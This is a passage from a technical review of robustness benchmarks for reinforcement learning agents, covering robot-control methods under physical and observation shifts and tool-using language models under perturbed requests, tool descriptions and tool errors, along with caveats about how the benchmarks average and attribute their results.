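Whether robustness to one shift carries over to another seems to depend more on whether both demand the same skill from the agent than on whether they affect the same component. In the classification by Wibowo and colleagues, changed colours belong to the initial state and moving backgrounds to the transition dynamics, yet robustness carried over between them. Weather and road layout both belong to the initial state, but in the driving tests SVEA had a return of 98 in easy weather and 3 on new roads.

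Robustness also carried over poorly in a test with robot arms. When only the background changed, PIE-G had a return of 305 and DrQ-v2 had 48. When a different model of arm replaced the one used in training, their returns were 103 and 76. All seven methods lost between 75% and 84% of their training return with the new arms, so being good at ignoring the background helped little with controlling an unfamiliar arm.

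Rankings can reverse even when only the strength of a shift changes. On tasks where a simulated robot stands and walks, SGQN had a higher return than PIE-G under mild changes in colour and lighting (332 against 260) but a lower return under strong changes (131 against 224).

### Methods designed for a particular shift

Many training methods aim to protect against one kind of shift. RobustRLlib, a library that Chen and colleagues released in October 2026, lets researchers test whether these methods also protect against others. It contains 23 algorithms, six standard and 17 designed for robustness. The tests cover 273 perturbation configurations, each a particular disturbance at a particular strength. For the main tests, Chen and colleagues trained each algorithm with five seeds, froze the policies and ran 20 episodes per condition, using the same evaluation seed throughout.

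The robust methods' average lead over the standard ones shrinks from 10.3 to 5.1 points as shifts get stronger. Only part of this lead comes from their protective features, because most robust methods add something to a standard algorithm, and some start from a better-than-average one. For example, three methods that learn from recorded data build on an algorithm called IQL and also train on futures generated by a model of the environment. They scored 9.8 points higher than the average standard algorithm, but only 2.5 points higher than IQL. The 95% interval for the 2.5-point lead runs from −0.3 to 4.9, so the generated futures may not have helped at all.

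The evidence is stronger for methods that learn by acting in the environment. Methods that change how the agent learns beat their base algorithms by 5.5 points on average, and methods that change the training environment beat theirs by 6.6. Both intervals exclude zero. Longer training may have contributed to the 5.5-point gain, since two methods in that group followed their published settings and trained for about five million steps, while standard PPO trained for two million.

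In a separate test, Chen and colleagues applied 22 disturbances to Hopper, the one-legged robot. Among the methods that learn by acting, two stood out:

- DR-SAC varies physical properties such as gravity and motor strength during training. It did best under changed dynamics, its intended target, and also when the robot's actions were delayed.
- ATLA-SA-PPO trains against an opponent that distorts the observations. It did best under disturbed observations, its intended target, and also under disturbed actions.

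Each method therefore did best on its own target and on one other kind of shift. But other methods with the same targets did less well, and among methods that learn from recorded data, the best one depended on the shift. Chen and colleagues conclude that a method's target doesn't reliably predict its strengths.

DR-SAC's results also show why testers need to know the conditions an agent trained under. On the three simulated robots that hop, walk or run, DR-SAC trained with gravity, body proportions and motor strength up to 10% above or below normal. The mildest shift in the main tests is a change of exactly 10%, which is at the limit of DR-SAC's training range but new to an algorithm trained only under normal conditions.

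Robust task performance doesn't guarantee safe behaviour either. In one test, a simulated robot arm had to open a drawer under changes such as altered friction and delayed actions. DR-PPO and SPiDR-PPO both succeeded in 99.6% of episodes. But DR-PPO exceeded the limit on joint strain in every episode, while SPiDR-PPO, which is designed to respect such limits while completing the task, stayed within it in 84%.

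The battery-inserting robot kept 95% of its score under changed gravity but only 33% with blurred images. This result is less direct evidence about reinforcement learning, because Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the robot's policy on expert demonstrations. The score also measures how closely the robot's joints follow a recorded demonstration, so a policy could lose points for deviating from the recording and still insert the battery.

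### Several shifts at once

A robot in use may face worn motors, noisy sensors and delays at the same time. Chen and colleagues tested such combinations on Hopper and on Pusher, an arm that pushes an object to a goal. They used ATLA-SA-PPO, the strongest of the methods that learn by acting, and RORL, the strongest of those that learn from recorded data.

Combining the shifts reduced scores more than any single shift on both tasks, and both methods fell below half of their normal score. Among the single shifts, physical changes did the most damage. Delays were the second most harmful on Hopper, where they reduced the score by about two-thirds, since a late correction can make the robot fall. On Pusher, moving the goal was second and reduced the score by about a quarter.

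It is hardly surprising that several problems are worse than one. A more informative question is whether they make each other worse. For two shifts A and B, the interaction is

interaction = loss under both − (loss under A + loss under B)

Suppose a robot normally scores 100, and loses 20 points with a weak motor alone and 30 with a delay alone. Without an interaction, it would lose 50 points with both. If it loses 70, the interaction is 20 points, perhaps because the weak motor leaves too little force to correct the late movements.

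On Hopper, delays alone cut the score by about two-thirds, and physical changes alone cut it by even more. The combined loss can't equal the sum of these losses, because the sum is more than the whole score. Once the robot has already fallen, a second shift can't lower the score much further, so a small combined loss in such a test would not show that the shifts offset each other. Measuring interactions properly requires shifts mild enough to leave room for further losses. It also requires many conditions. Testing every combination of two shifts takes four conditions, including the normal one, and six shifts take 64.

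### Language models that use tools

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, study language models that complete requests by calling software tools, such as a program that looks up a bank balance. The benchmark has 199 tasks and 22 kinds of perturbation, each based on a fault that developers have reported or researchers have documented. Zhou and colleagues sort them into four groups:

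| Group | What changes | Average fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Typing errors in the request, or reworded requests and tool descriptions | Less than 5 points |
| Action | An extra tool with the same name as the right one, or a similar function | Mostly 10 to 20 points |
| Reward | Misleading names and descriptions, for example about a tool's cost or speed | About 40 points |
| Transition | The first tool call returns an error, such as a timeout | About 30 points |

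The "reward" group differs from the reward shifts of Wibowo and colleagues because the rule for scoring an answer stays the same. Only the text that the model reads about the tools changes, which is closer to an observation shift in their classification. Models that cope with typing errors are therefore not robust to every kind of change in their input.

Some of the 21 models were trained by reinforcement learning and others were not. Larger models were more accurate on the original tasks but not consistently more robust. LoopTool was trained by reinforcement learning, and its 32-billion-parameter version was more accurate than its 8-billion-parameter version on the original tasks (78% against 71%) but slightly less accurate when tool descriptions were misleading (27% against 29%).

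Comparing finished models can't establish whether training on one shift protects against another, because the models differ in many ways. Zhou and colleagues instead compared two versions of a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Other researchers had trained the first by reinforcement learning on ordinary tool tasks. Zhou and colleagues trained the second with the same method on perturbed tasks, which covered the first three groups of perturbations but contained no tool errors. The table shows each version's accuracy on the original tasks and how many percentage points it fell under each group of perturbations.

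| Version | Original tasks | Observation | Action | Reward | Transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 60.8 | 1.4 | 19.5 | 44.6 | 23.7 |
| Trained on ordinary tasks | 63.8 | 2.0 | 14.3 | 45.0 | 31.5 |
| Trained on perturbed tasks | 64.3 | 0.9 | 14.7 | 33.1 | 23.1 |

Training on perturbed tasks reduced the performance drop caused by tool errors by 8.4 points, or 27%, even though the training tasks included no such errors. It did not change the drop caused by duplicate tools, which the training tasks did include.

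Zhou and colleagues attribute the carry-over to persistence after an error. In these tests, the version of the model trained on ordinary tasks failed 808 times, and in 380 of those failures it made no second call. The version trained on perturbed tasks failed 702 times, about 240 of them without a second call. It made more wrong calls (about 460 against 428), but this increase was smaller than the drop in failures without a second call.

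The 27% is relative to training on ordinary tasks, which had itself increased the loss from tool errors from 23.7 to 31.5 points. With training on perturbed tasks, the loss was roughly the same as in the original model. Accuracy after an error was 37.1% for the original model, 32.3% after ordinary training and 41.2% after perturbed training. Perturbed training therefore improved on the original model, but about half of its advantage over ordinary training comes from avoiding the decline that ordinary training caused.

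The test also gives a model full credit for calling the correct tool again after an error, even when the error was a refused authorization. In real use, repeating an unauthorized call would often fail again, and asking the user might be better.

A second experiment measured how much training on observation and action perturbations helps with misleading descriptions. Accuracy on the misleading tasks was 18.8% after ordinary training, 23.0% after training on observation and action perturbations, and 30.3% when the training set, kept at the same size, also included misleading descriptions. Training on the other shifts thus provided a little over a third of the improvement that came from including misleading descriptions as well.

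These experiments are the most direct evidence here on transfer, because the compared versions share a starting model and training method. But Zhou and colleagues report only one trained model for each version and calculate their intervals from variation between tasks. The intervals therefore don't account for variation between training seeds, which could change the amount of transfer.

### Time, cause and averages

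Unlike the crash test of Fujimoto and colleagues, none of these benchmarks reports how a frozen policy's performance changes over the episodes before and after a shift. Many of the plots from Robust-Gymnasium and OmniPiano show performance during training. RobustRLlib includes some changes within an episode, such as motors that weaken to 80% of their strength over 1,000 steps. But it summarises each test in a single score, which doesn't show whether the robot slowed down from the start or fell near the end.

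RobustRLlib comes close to a causal contrast because it runs the same frozen policies with the same evaluation seed under normal and shifted conditions. Subtracting a policy's normal return from its matching shifted return would estimate how much each shift affects that policy. The published intervals instead describe how the advantage of one group of algorithms over another might vary with new training seeds.

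AgentRobustBench also gives the same model the original and perturbed versions of a task, and removes the randomness from the model's choice of words. However, some of its published losses in accuracy are calculated from different sets of tasks. Accuracy on the original tasks is an average over all five sources of tasks, but one source doesn't support the action and reward perturbations. Suppose a model solves 90% of the tasks from that source and 60% of the rest, and the source supplies a third of all tasks. Its average on the original tasks is 70%. An action or reward perturbation with no effect would leave it at 60% on the remaining tasks, which would look like a ten-point loss. Comparing each perturbed task with its own original would avoid this problem.

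Averages within a benchmark can also combine scores from opposite shifts. At the most severe level for Hopper, RobustRLlib tests gravity at 60% and at 140% of its normal strength. A policy that scores 90 in weak gravity and 10 in strong gravity has the same average as one that scores 50 in both.

An average over all perturbations can also hide which agent handles a particular shift better. In AgentRobustBench, MUA-RL-32B and Qwen3-14B have almost the same average accuracy on perturbed tasks, 52.7% and 52.9%. But MUA-RL-32B is more accurate with duplicate or similar tools (69% against 61%) and slightly less accurate after tool errors (47% against 50%). If an operator expects both problems equally often, MUA-RL-32B has the higher expected accuracy, at about 58% against 55%. If nine out of ten problems are tool errors, Qwen3-14B has the higher expected accuracy, at about 51% against 49%.
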